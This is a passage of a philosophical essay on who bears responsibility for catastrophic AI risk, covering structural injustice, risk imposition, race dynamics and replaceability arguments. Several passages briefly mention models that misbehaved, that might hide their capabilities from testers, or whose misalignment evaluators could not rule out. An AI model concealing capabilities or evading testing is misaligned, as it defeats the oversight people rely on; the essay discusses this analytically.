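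The danger also may not be an injustice in Young's sense. Sweatshops harm one group and benefit another, whereas a catastrophe might kill everyone, including the chief executive. The injustice is clearest for people who would get little from the technology and had no say in the risk. But much of Young's reasoning applies even if the danger is not an injustice. If many people's ordinary behaviour sustains a serious danger and only joint action can reduce it, they have reason to act together, whoever the victims would be.

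### How much each person should do

Sharing a duty does not mean sharing it equally. In a talk that the Carnegie Council, an organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, summarised, Young gave four guides to where people should put their energy:

- Power: people who can influence the system should use that influence. A large clothing brand can demand better conditions from its suppliers, while a shopper cannot.
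- Privilege: people who benefit from the system should do more, even if they have little power. Young's 2004 article explains that they can adapt to change without serious hardship. A student who buys cheap shirts is an example.
- Interest: people whom the system harms share the duty to change it. Factory workers have the strongest interest in better conditions and know most about them, although they usually need support from others.
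- Collective ability: people who belong to a group that is already able to organise, such as a union or a student body, should make use of it.

Here is how the guides might apply to the six people, if we treat the race between AI companies as the system that needs to change.

| Person | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Great: can slow the company down and lobby for rules that bind its rivals too | Great | Would suffer in a catastrophe, but gains from winning the race | Great: can approach other companies and governments |
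| Researcher who trains models | Some, because the skill is scarce | High pay | Would suffer in a catastrophe | Great: 149 teammates with the same skill |
| Safety researcher | Some, because outsiders would trust their evidence | High pay | Would suffer in a catastrophe | Great: colleagues, and safety researchers elsewhere |
| Subscriber | Almost none alone | A useful product | Would suffer in a catastrophe | Little, unless a campaign already exists |
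| Early investor | Some, through access to the founders | Great, if the shares have risen | Would suffer in a catastrophe, but gains from growth | Some, with other investors |
| Index-fund saver | Almost none alone | A slightly larger pension | Would suffer in a catastrophe | Some, if fellow savers or a union press the trustees |

The researchers' duties are much greater under the guides than under individualism, which makes them responsible only for faults in their own work. Under the guides, each researcher should also use the team's strength to press for change. The saver, who has no responsibility on most accounts, also has a small duty, which might mean signing a letter to the pension trustees.

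These six people's interests differ less than those of shoppers and workers in the clothing industry, who are separate groups. All six would be among the victims of a catastrophe, so the subscriber, unlike a clothes shopper in a rich country, has a selfish reason to support safety rules. But the chief executive and the early investor, who have a lot of power, also gain from leaving things as they are. Young noticed the same pattern among clothing companies and suggested that people with less power should put pressure on those with more.

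### Failing in a duty without blame

In her foreword to Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to separating this duty so sharply from blame. She argued that people who have a duty to act and keep failing to do so must eventually become blameworthy, because otherwise they could put it off forever.

Barry and Ferracioli make a similar criticism in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They argue that it is inconsistent to tell people they have weighty reasons to act now, but then ignore their failure to act when deciding what they should do later. It is also unfair, because a country that had wasted its money would have less to give, and so would owe less, than one that had saved and already been generous. And people would have little incentive to act if they knew their failure would later be ignored. Barry and Ferracioli ask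 whether Young would still disregard that failure after twenty years of avoidable suffering.

In Young's view, according to a review of *Responsibility for Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people may decide for themselves how much they can do, but others can criticise them for doing too little or for choosing something useless. Young also gives a practical reason for avoiding blame in the 2005 article, arguing that people who feel accused tend to become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which makes it harder to get them to work together.

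Barry and Ferracioli doubt this too. They think campaigners' open blaming of Nike helped to mobilise shoppers, who could see they were wearing the company's shoes. They also deny that ordinary blame clears everyone except the main culprit. Several people can be liable for the same harm, as the seven directors might be for a release, so blaming an AI company's leaders need not excuse its investors. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises a related worry, that Young's model plays down the guilt of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the war in Iraq.

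Nussbaum's objection seems right, but Young's model can accommodate it. We can blame people for failing to help change a system without blaming them for everything the system does. Suppose the early investor could easily have pressed the founders to support safety rules, knew this, and did nothing for ten years. The investor would be at fault for doing nothing, but that would not make them to blame for the release. Accepting this brings Young's model closer to the liability model, as Barry and Ferracioli say it would, but people can still have the duty before they have done anything wrong.

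### Everyone's task and no one's

Young admits that changing institutions is "everyone's task and no one's in particular". The 40 million subscribers might all agree that they share a duty to make AI safer but each wait for the others to begin. People also take part in many harmful systems at once, and someone who tried to reform the clothing industry, the housing market and AI development would have little time for anything else.

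Young answers that we shouldn't shrink our duties to a comfortable size because the world's problems are so large, but that nobody has to solve everything alone. She says people should prioritize the worst injustices and places where they have some influence. They may also choose a cause because it already has a promising movement, since joining one achieves more than acting alone. If there is no movement, a few people have to start one. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, goes further, arguing that everyone has a responsibility to take part in global civil society, including cross-border campaigns and associations.

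These replies help people decide what to work on, but not how much work is enough. A subscriber who signs one petition could claim to have done their share, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. Role duties are much more definite. If a director is supposed to read the safety report before voting, others can check whether they did.

This suggests a way to combine the two accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether people have a duty to create a body that can act when none exists. Young's argument implies that they often do, because a shared duty may require new institutions and new jobs within them. For AI, people could press for an outside inspector with the power to stop a release. Preventing a reckless launch would then be one person's job as well as a vague duty shared by millions, and the public could blame that person for failing to do it.

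## Whether the risk is wrongly imposed, and whether sincere belief excuses

So far we have only assumed that the invented company's release was wrong. An inspector with the power to stop it would first have to decide whether it was. If it is permissible for the leaders to accept a 2% chance of catastrophe for the sake of a very useful product, the researchers who helped them and the investors who funded them are not complicit in a wrong.

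### The taxi driver and the atmosphere

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. Almost anyone would refuse if the driver offered to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the chance of disaster, about eight billion lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back. But an AI model can do far more good than a taxi that arrives five minutes early, so we can't conclude much from the comparison until we know how large the benefits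 are.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a closer parallel. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström stresses that the project tested the bomb in July 1945 without knowing that the disaster was impossible. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, thinks instead that calculations had removed reasonable doubt before the test. The report dates from 1946, so its last sentence is weak evidence of what the project's leaders had read before the test. Both writers think the test was acceptable only if the evidence of safety was extremely strong.

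Neither demands zero risk. Häggström would ignore a chance of 1 in 10³⁰, which is less than the chance of starting a global catastrophe by crossing the street. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people in expectation (8 billion deaths multiplied by their probability). Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. The invented company can't use this reply, because a 2% chance is not tiny. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected toll is 160 million.

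The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction would not justify halting AI development, since AI might save humanity from other dangers. But Häggström points out that companies cannot use this argument to justify a new 2% risk with every model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, catastrophe would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The risks may not be independent, since one release that goes well could be evidence that the next will too. Even so, leaders who think 2% is acceptable need to say whether they mean for one model or for the whole programme.

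### Saunders's conditions

Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, proposes eight principles for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most things a person can. Two of the principles concern any decision that might lead to disaster.

The first is to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, some of the people deciding should have no money or power at stake. The second is to impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders thinks estimated benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, because the estimates might be wrong, but ten times might be. Independent reviewers should check the case. Saunders also ranks kinds of evidence, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom, and doubts that AI companies can reach the top levels.

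The invented company fails the first condition because its leaders decided alone. It would meet the second only if its benefits were worth about 1.6 billion lives, ten times its expected death toll of 160 million. Saunders also suggests that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom, a twentieth of the company's 2%, would probably have been too high for the atomic test.

Four more principles apply to races. A company should write down in advance when it would stop, keep checking how close its rivals are, compare the harm of a rival winning with the harm of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The last two principles are to avoid giving power to people nobody can hold to account, and to notice when you can no longer keep to your own principles.

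### The case for going ahead

Delay can also lead to deaths, because about 60 million people die each year and AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths by speeding up medicine. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI would prevent all of them as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths. It would still be worthwhile if it removed the whole 2% risk of extinction, because that would save 160 million lives in expectation. But if it only cut the risk from 2% to 1.5%, it would save 40 million, fewer than would be lost. This calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

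Another part of the race defence is that a company cannot remove the danger by stopping, because its rivals would carry on and might be less careful. There is some evidence that companies differ in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, while those three scored 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. However, if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI or Google would be more likely to lead than any of the companies that failed, and OpenAI beat Anthropic on risk assessment. The defence depends on the gap between Anthropic and the company that would replace it, which is probably much smaller than the gap between top and bottom.

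A careful company may also change how its rivals behave, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei argues that showing how to build AI responsibly raises standards across the industry, and that a company at the frontier can do this far better. He lists steps that cost Anthropic money or political goodwill: supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular; building strong safeguards against biological weapons; delaying its Mythos model; and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

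The critic, Nathan Calvin, also listed examples, including $500 billion of computing deals and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy. The new version dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was low enough. Amodei called the deals ordinary business and said the company needed the flexibility. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still not good enough. His view is compatible with the race defence, which requires only that the world be safer with the company in the race than without it.

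### When racing lowers the risk

We can test that requirement with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays out of the race. If the company enters, it has a 25% chance of leading, which would cut the risk to 6%. Entering therefore lowers the average risk to 9%, because (0.25 × 6%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 9%.

But another strong competitor may make everyone hurry, which adds risk. It may also persuade rivals and governments to adopt better standards, which removes some. In general, racing lowers the risk if

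*q* × (*R* − *C*) + *S* > *H*

where *q* is the company's chance of leading, *R* is the risk if a rival leads, *C* is the risk if the careful company leads, *S* is the reduction from better standards and *H* is the increase from hurrying.

| What the careful company does | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 10% |
| Races, and hurrying adds 0.5 percentage points | 9.5% |
| Races, and hurrying adds 2 points | 11% |
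| Races, and hurrying adds 2 points but better standards remove 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Races, and hurrying adds 0.5 points, but the risk if it leads is 9% instead of 6% | 10.25% |

In the second row, racing saves 40 million lives in expectation if a catastrophe would kill everyone, so staying out only to avoid personal complicity would be hard to defend. In the third row, racing causes 80 million additional deaths in expectation. The company's leaders and their critics might honestly disagree about which row describes the company's situation, since nobody has measured how much one more competitor speeds up the others.

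The table also leaves out the possibility that everyone slows down together. Suppose that if the careful company stays out of the race, there is a 20% chance of an agreement that would cut the risk to 3%. The overall risk if it stays out is then 8.6%. If entering the race halves the chance of agreement, the overall risk if it enters is 8.85%, even on the second row's assumptions, so the defence narrowly fails.

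Companies can slow down somewhat without an agreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after their models misbehaved. A long pause by one company is harder to justify. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, a company that paused alone would fall behind without reducing the total risk much, but when companies loosen their commitments, development speeds up, which gives them a reason to loosen further. A company that defends its risky decisions by pointing to the race should therefore push hard for rules that bind its rivals as well as itself.

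### Why consent still matters

Critics say a company has no right to make this bet, even if it calculates that the bet is worth making. In an online debate in 2025, a defender of racing compared an AI company to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient. A critic replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. The critic also thought that the rule against building a doomsday machine applies even when others are building one, just as nobody may murder a man because others plan to kill him. The defender answered that a country may reasonably keep its nuclear weapons while its enemies have theirs, although this too risks disaster.

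The nuclear example shows that some people accept exceptions to the rule, but governments that keep nuclear weapons can at least claim to act for their citizens. An AI company's leaders have no comparable authority.

Häggström accepts that we can't require everyone's individual consent. If each person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project that put others at risk. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A surgeon may operate without consent on a patient who is unconscious, but that exception doesn't apply here because the public can be asked.

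Consent would change who had accepted the 2% risk, though not its size, and would let people without shares in the company check the company's reasoning. The invented company's leaders would have a much better defence if a well-informed legislature had licensed the release, although people in other countries would still have had no vote.

### What insiders and reviewers say

Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted two senior colleagues to describe their own fears (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and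 was speaking personally, said that senior employees are more concerned than junior ones, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

These people know a lot about the technology, but their figures are judgments, not measurements. They are also safety researchers, and people who worry about AI are more likely to choose that job.

Outside reviewers thought the immediate danger was much smaller. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways the company had not noticed. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that the catastrophic risk from misalignment was low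 as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

METR had been more reassuring in the spring, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the danger from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, very low but not negligible, and found Anthropic's evidence generally clear. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.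 Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Hubinger and the reviewers may all be right, because Hubinger was estimating the danger from a decade of AI development and the reviewers were judging particular models. If so, each release may be defensible on its own, and any wrong would lie in continuing towards much more dangerous systems without knowing how to control them. An employee could then be complicit in the programme without being complicit in a wrongful release.

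On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement alleges that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges. Six days later, in *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories. The signatories include Christopher Kutz, the theorist of complicity.

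The statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement about catastrophe. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The statement also doesn't address whether the world would be safer if Anthropic left the race, which the race defence depends on.

### If the sceptics are right

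Häggström's case rests on three claims: that machines could become far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, that this could happen soon, and that the machines might develop harmful goals unless developers prevent it. Sceptics reject at least one of these. Häggström agrees that the timing is open to reasonable debate.

Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, but such answers may reflect little more than a mood. Cotra, who takes the danger seriously, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust estimates of almost zero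 as well as estimates of 10%.

If the true risk is negligible, we should judge an AI release by its ordinary effects, as we would any other product launch. But leaders who believe the release is dangerous can still be reckless. Someone who points a gun at a stranger, thinks there is a 2% chance that it is loaded and pulls the trigger has acted very recklessly, even if the gun was empty. A sceptical investor who has examined the evidence can therefore be innocent of recklessness while the chief executive, who puts the risk at 2%, is not.

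### Justification and excuse

Many people at AI companies believe their work makes a catastrophe less likely. If they are right, and racing is a permissible way to reduce the risk, they have a justification. If they are wrong but had good reasons for their belief, they may have an excuse.

Whether an act is justified or merely excused matters to anyone who helps with it. People may help with a justified act, but when someone is excused because of a mistake, that excuse does not cover helpers who can see the mistake. The person who made the mistake also loses the excuse once they learn the truth.

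In the 2025 debate, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable defended the work as reducing existential risk overall, but put the chance that it was a terrible mistake at about 25%. Admitting this openly counts against wilful blindness. But if the work did prove to be a mistake, the employee could hardly claim to have been unaware of the possibility, and would have to argue that the risk was reasonable to take.

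Whether the risk was wrongly imposed depends on how much good or harm each outcome would do. Suppose the work has a 75% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and a 25% chance of raising it. The gamble breaks even if the increase would be 0.03 points, three times the reduction. So being probably right that the work will help is not enough to justify it if the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit.

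The employee also argued that most colleagues were not bad people, because they did not believe their work was harmful. A critic replied that this does not remove responsibility. In the critic's example, someone who works hard to elect a politician they think is principled has some duty to help repair the damage if that politician then causes thousands of deaths. That seems true, but a duty to help repair harm does not imply blame for it. To show that AI employees are to blame, the critic needs to show that they should have known their work was harmful.

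### What people ought to have found out

The employee accepted that critics could reasonably accuse staff at the leading labs of negligence or wilful ignorance, and thought this might be the staff's main moral failing. Any ignorance would be blameworthy only if they should have found out more. How much someone should find out depends on the stakes, so someone who helps to build a machine that might kill everyone should read the arguments that it will.

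Nobody senior at these companies can say the issue never came up. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Amodei and three other Anthropic leaders signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Staff whose leaders issue such warnings have an obvious reason to investigate. One participant in the debate thought this made them worse placed than tobacco workers to plead ignorance. The Anthropic employee replied that failing to engage with uncomfortable arguments is a fault most people share, which may well be true, but most people's jobs don't put so many lives at risk.

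Subscribers and small investors have less reason to investigate, and some may have relied on a company's reputation for safety. If *The MisAnthropic Statement* is right that Anthropic exploits its reputation for safety, the people that reputation attracted have a better excuse, at least until they hear the accusation and have a chance to look into it.

### Convenient beliefs

People can also sincerely believe something because it suits them. In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that an old ship is fit to carry emigrants. The owner stifles his doubts by telling himself that it has survived many voyages, and he sincerely believes it is safe when it sails. When it sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford thought he would have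 been no less guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

AI leaders who take comfort from past releases risk making the same mistake. Häggström argues that safety testing seems to have worked mostly because no model has yet been capable enough to show whether it works. Testers cannot try every situation, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do.

An employee with valuable shares may still be right that their company is the most careful. But Saunders thinks that even people who have spent years trying to make a system safe cannot be relied on to think critically about its dangers. History also gives some reason to doubt such beliefs. According to Häggström, the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought the world needed it to build the technology, but at most one of them could have been the safest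 choice.

One way to test a belief like this is to ask what would change it. If a researcher says "I would stop if we released a model after failing our own safety tests," colleagues can hold the researcher to that. If the company then releases such a model and the researcher finds a new reason to stay, it is much harder to believe the researcher is acting in good faith.

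## Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

People who work for, pay or fund an AI company can accept that the company's release was wrong and still defend themselves by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will". The accounts of responsibility disagree about this defence more than about anything else. It may be a complete defence if only outcomes matter. Kutz gives it almost no weight, because he holds people accountable for what they join in regardless of the difference they make.

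People often confuse this defence with the claim that their own share is too small to matter. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, treats them as separate problems. A replaceable person cannot change the outcome by refusing, because someone else would take their place. When a person's share is small, the outcome is still open and depends on how many people act, but one person more or less seems to make no difference.

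The invented company has examples of both excuses. The researcher who trains models does substantial work, but the company can hire a replacement if they resign. If the subscriber cancels, nobody subscribes in their place, but the company loses only $20 out of $800 million a month. A good answer to one excuse may therefore not answer the other.

### George and the keener rival

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will certainly go to a rival without such scruples who would probably push the research harder.

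Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objects that they ignore the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and so can't make sense of George's integrity, which would require him to live by his deepest commitments.

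A utilitarian might try to avoid this conclusion by pointing to side effects, such as George's guilt or the example he would set. Williams doubts that these would change the answer. If taking the job is best, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards and shouldn't count for much. George's decision is also too private to set much of an example, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds.

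Williams accepted that outcomes sometimes settle the matter. In his other example, a captain is about to have 20 prisoners shot, but offers to free 19 of them if a visitor will shoot the other. As MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, Williams thought the visitor should probably shoot. He objected to treating that answer as obvious.

### The difference one worker makes

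George knows what will happen if he refuses the job, but real candidates have to estimate it. MacAskill begins with a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where the next-best candidate would save nine. By taking the job, the worker saves only one more life a week.

This calculation assumes that the number of jobs is fixed. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, published by an organisation that gives careers advice, asks how many extra jobs appear when one more person enters a field. In an ordinary labour market, the answer is between zero and one. Another willing worker lowers pay very slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some workers go elsewhere. If both respond equally strongly, the new entrant creates half a job on average. We can write this as

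*j* = *h* / (*h* + *w*)

where *j* is the expected number of extra jobs, *h* is the percentage by which employers expand hiring when pay falls by 1%, and *w* is the percentage of workers who leave. If employers hire 1.5% more people and 0.5% of workers leave, *j* is 0.75.

The marginal effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if I take it and what happens if I don't. If *m* is my output and *r* is my replacement's, then

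marginal effect = (*m* − *r*) + (*j* × *r*)

The first part swaps my work for my replacement's. The second part accounts for the chance that I add a worker to the field instead of displacing one, assuming that this extra worker is about as productive as my replacement.

*j* need not be zero for George, even though somebody will certainly fill the post he turns down. The person who takes it might come from another weapons laboratory, which would then need a new chemist. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls such a chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect". If the last laboratory in the chain can't find anyone, George's refusal has left weapons research with one fewer chemist.

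Suppose George would produce 6 units of weapons research a year and his rival would produce 10. Suppose also that the researcher who trains models makes the company's next model arrive 10 days sooner, and that their replacement would make it arrive 8 days sooner.

| Extra jobs created (*j*) | George's effect on weapons research | Researcher's effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 units less | 2 days sooner |
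| 0.25 | 1.5 units less | 4 days sooner |
| 0.4 | No change | 5.2 days sooner |
| 0.5 | 1 unit more | 6 days sooner |
| 1 | 6 units more | 10 days sooner |

George slows the research down only if *j* is below 0.4, so the case for taking the job depends on a fact about the labour market that he is unlikely to know. The researcher speeds up the next model whatever *j* is. Even if they create only half a job, they have 60% of their apparent effect.

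80,000 Hours once used a simpler version of the replaceability argument as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), writing that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". It added that an employer's first choice is usually better at the job than the second, so a first choice who accepts usually increases the good or harm the job does.

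The value of *j* varies greatly between occupations. It is close to zero where rules limit the number of posts, as they do for trainee doctors in the UK. It may be below a half in banking, because bankers can easily move to similar work. It may be close to one at specialised employers that would hire more good candidates if they could find them.

Leading AI companies may resemble those specialised employers, since few people can train the best models. But Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* argues that even these employers have to decide how good a candidate must be. A company that has just hired a strong researcher may set a higher standard for the next one, which would bring *j* back towards the ordinary market figure. 80,000 Hours found little evidence about individual occupations, so an AI researcher who is sure they are replaceable is probably too confident.

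### The arms dealer's answer

If a researcher really is replaceable, they may have less reason to refuse the work. Whether they are less responsible if they do it is a separate question.

Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else would make the sales if he didn't. His competitors might deliver the same weapons on the same day at the same price. Gardner replies that the dealer's own deals and the competitors' deals he prevented do not cancel out, because he has to justify only his own. Like the lender of the burglar's tools, the dealer could point to the wrongs he prevented only if he had acted in order to prevent them, and he acted for the money.

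On this view, replaceability may change what George should do, but he would still have to answer for making chemical weapons. "I took the job to slow the research down" might be a good answer. A colleague who took a similar job for the salary couldn't give that answer, even if he worked just as slowly. The 80,000 Hours post makes the related point that most non-utilitarian theories forbid shooting someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

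Another reason to accept Gardner's view is that treating replaceability as an excuse could leave nobody answerable for work that someone did knowingly and by choice. Suppose ten equally able people would all happily train a dangerous model. The excuse would then cover whichever of them got the job.

MacAskill argues for something close to the opposite view. He is asking which careers do the most good, not who is to blame, but if he is right, people whose replacements would have done the same harm may deserve little blame. He imagines Sophie becoming a petrochemical engineer so that she can give much of her salary to charity. If she causes no more carbon emissions than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill thinks that if the people most at risk from climate change knew all this, every one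 of them would ask her to take it. He concludes that the company's emissions give her no reason to refuse.

A researcher who uses this argument must be sure that they add nothing to the danger. By the formula above, a researcher who is as productive as their replacement adds nothing only if they create no extra jobs. If they create half a job on average, they must be at most half as productive as their replacement. MacAskill also excludes some jobs, such as being a hitman. He thinks jobs that change who gets hurt need a stronger defence, although this is less of a problem for an AI researcher if a catastrophe would kill everyone.

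MacAskill challenges anyone who disagrees to explain why we admire Oskar Schindler. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another owner would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Gardner can easily explain our admiration, because Schindler did this to save people. An owner who ran a factory just as inefficiently out of laziness would have deprived the Nazis of as much ammunition, but he would have had no good reason to give for making any.

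MacAskill has a better reply to the argument from integrity. To support Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm that he hated, and he seems to have shown great integrity in doing so. If George opposes chemical weapons only because they kill people, he too should welcome a job that lets him slow the research. But George may also be committed to never making such weapons himself, and this commitment is not obviously mistaken.

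Gardner's view seems the better one. A researcher who stays because they have good evidence that a more reckless person would replace them has a real defence, unlike one who stays for the money and thinks of this argument later.

### Harmless torturers

None of this helps the subscriber, whose excuse is that $20 is too little to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic example of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that sends a tiny extra current to a thousand victims. The victims suffer terribly, but none of them can feel the difference that any one torturer makes.

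Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, simplifies the example to one victim and a thousand switches. If 778 people have flipped their switches, the victim is in considerable pain, but would feel the same if only 777 had. So each of the 778 can apparently say they did no harm.

Parfit responded that people can harm others imperceptibly. Kagan finds this hard to believe about pain, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. Another approach is to divide the total harm equally among the people who caused it, as one might divide the deaths at Dresden among the airmen, but a person's share of a total is not the same as the difference they make. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four of them could have saved everyone. Dividing the total credits each of them with five lives, which would give the fifth person a reason to join in instead of saving a stranger who will otherwise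 die.

Kagan argues that at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel. If we asked the victim "are you in pain?" after each switch, the answer would be no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change at some switch. Nobody knows which switch that is, so each torturer risks flipping it.

Shopping can work in the same way. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases then make no difference, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more chickens, so each adds one chicken on average. The size of the crate doesn't change this average. If one purchase in a thousand triggers a thousand units of harm, each purchase does one unit of harm in expectation.

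In Kagan's example, a butcher orders one crate of chickens for every 25 he sells. If customers buy 67 in a day, he orders two crates, the same as if they had bought 66, so no customer made a difference. If they buy exactly 75, every customer did, because with one fewer sale he would have ordered two crates instead of three. A customer who doesn't know the day's total should still assume a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

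Suppose the invented company rents another 10,000 chips each time it gains a million subscribers. By Kagan's reasoning, one subscription has a one in a million chance of triggering that rental, so on average it adds a hundredth of a chip.

### Slack

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this calculation often fails in real markets. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's method seems to imply that each buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts, and so adds one shirt on average.

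But Richard's sales history shows that he will almost certainly not sell exactly 18,001 shirts this month. If the chance that he does is one in a billion, a purchase adds only 0.000005 of a shirt on average. Budolfson thinks supply chains usually have slack of this kind, such as meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food. The slack doesn't need to be large, as long as it is reliably there. American ranchers, for instance, choose the size of their herds mainly by how much land and money they have, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would have very little effect on herd size.

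Budolfson also thinks slack weakens the charge of complicity. If buying a chicken doesn't increase a factory farm's revenue, it is hard to see how the buyer has supported the farm.

His objection shows that we can't work out a buyer's effect without knowing something about the market. But even with slack, purchases together have an effect, since Richard would presumably stop printing if all his customers stopped buying. If most buyers have much less than the average effect, a few who buy when sales are near a threshold must have much more. So slack is a good excuse only for buyers who have reason to think the threshold is far away. Budolfson himself points out the uncomfortable result that, if we judge purchases only by their outcomes, factory farmers could make their customers' purchases acceptable by wasting more animals.

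Buying an AI subscription differs from buying a supermarket chicken because the money can go straight to the company, so a subscriber's $20 increases its revenue. Whether that affects the company's plans depends on how its leaders decide what to spend. If they have already signed contracts for computing and could borrow to cover a shortfall, one cancellation will almost certainly not change their plans. If they adjust the training budget every quarter to match revenue, Kagan's calculation is roughly right.

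### Helping without making a difference

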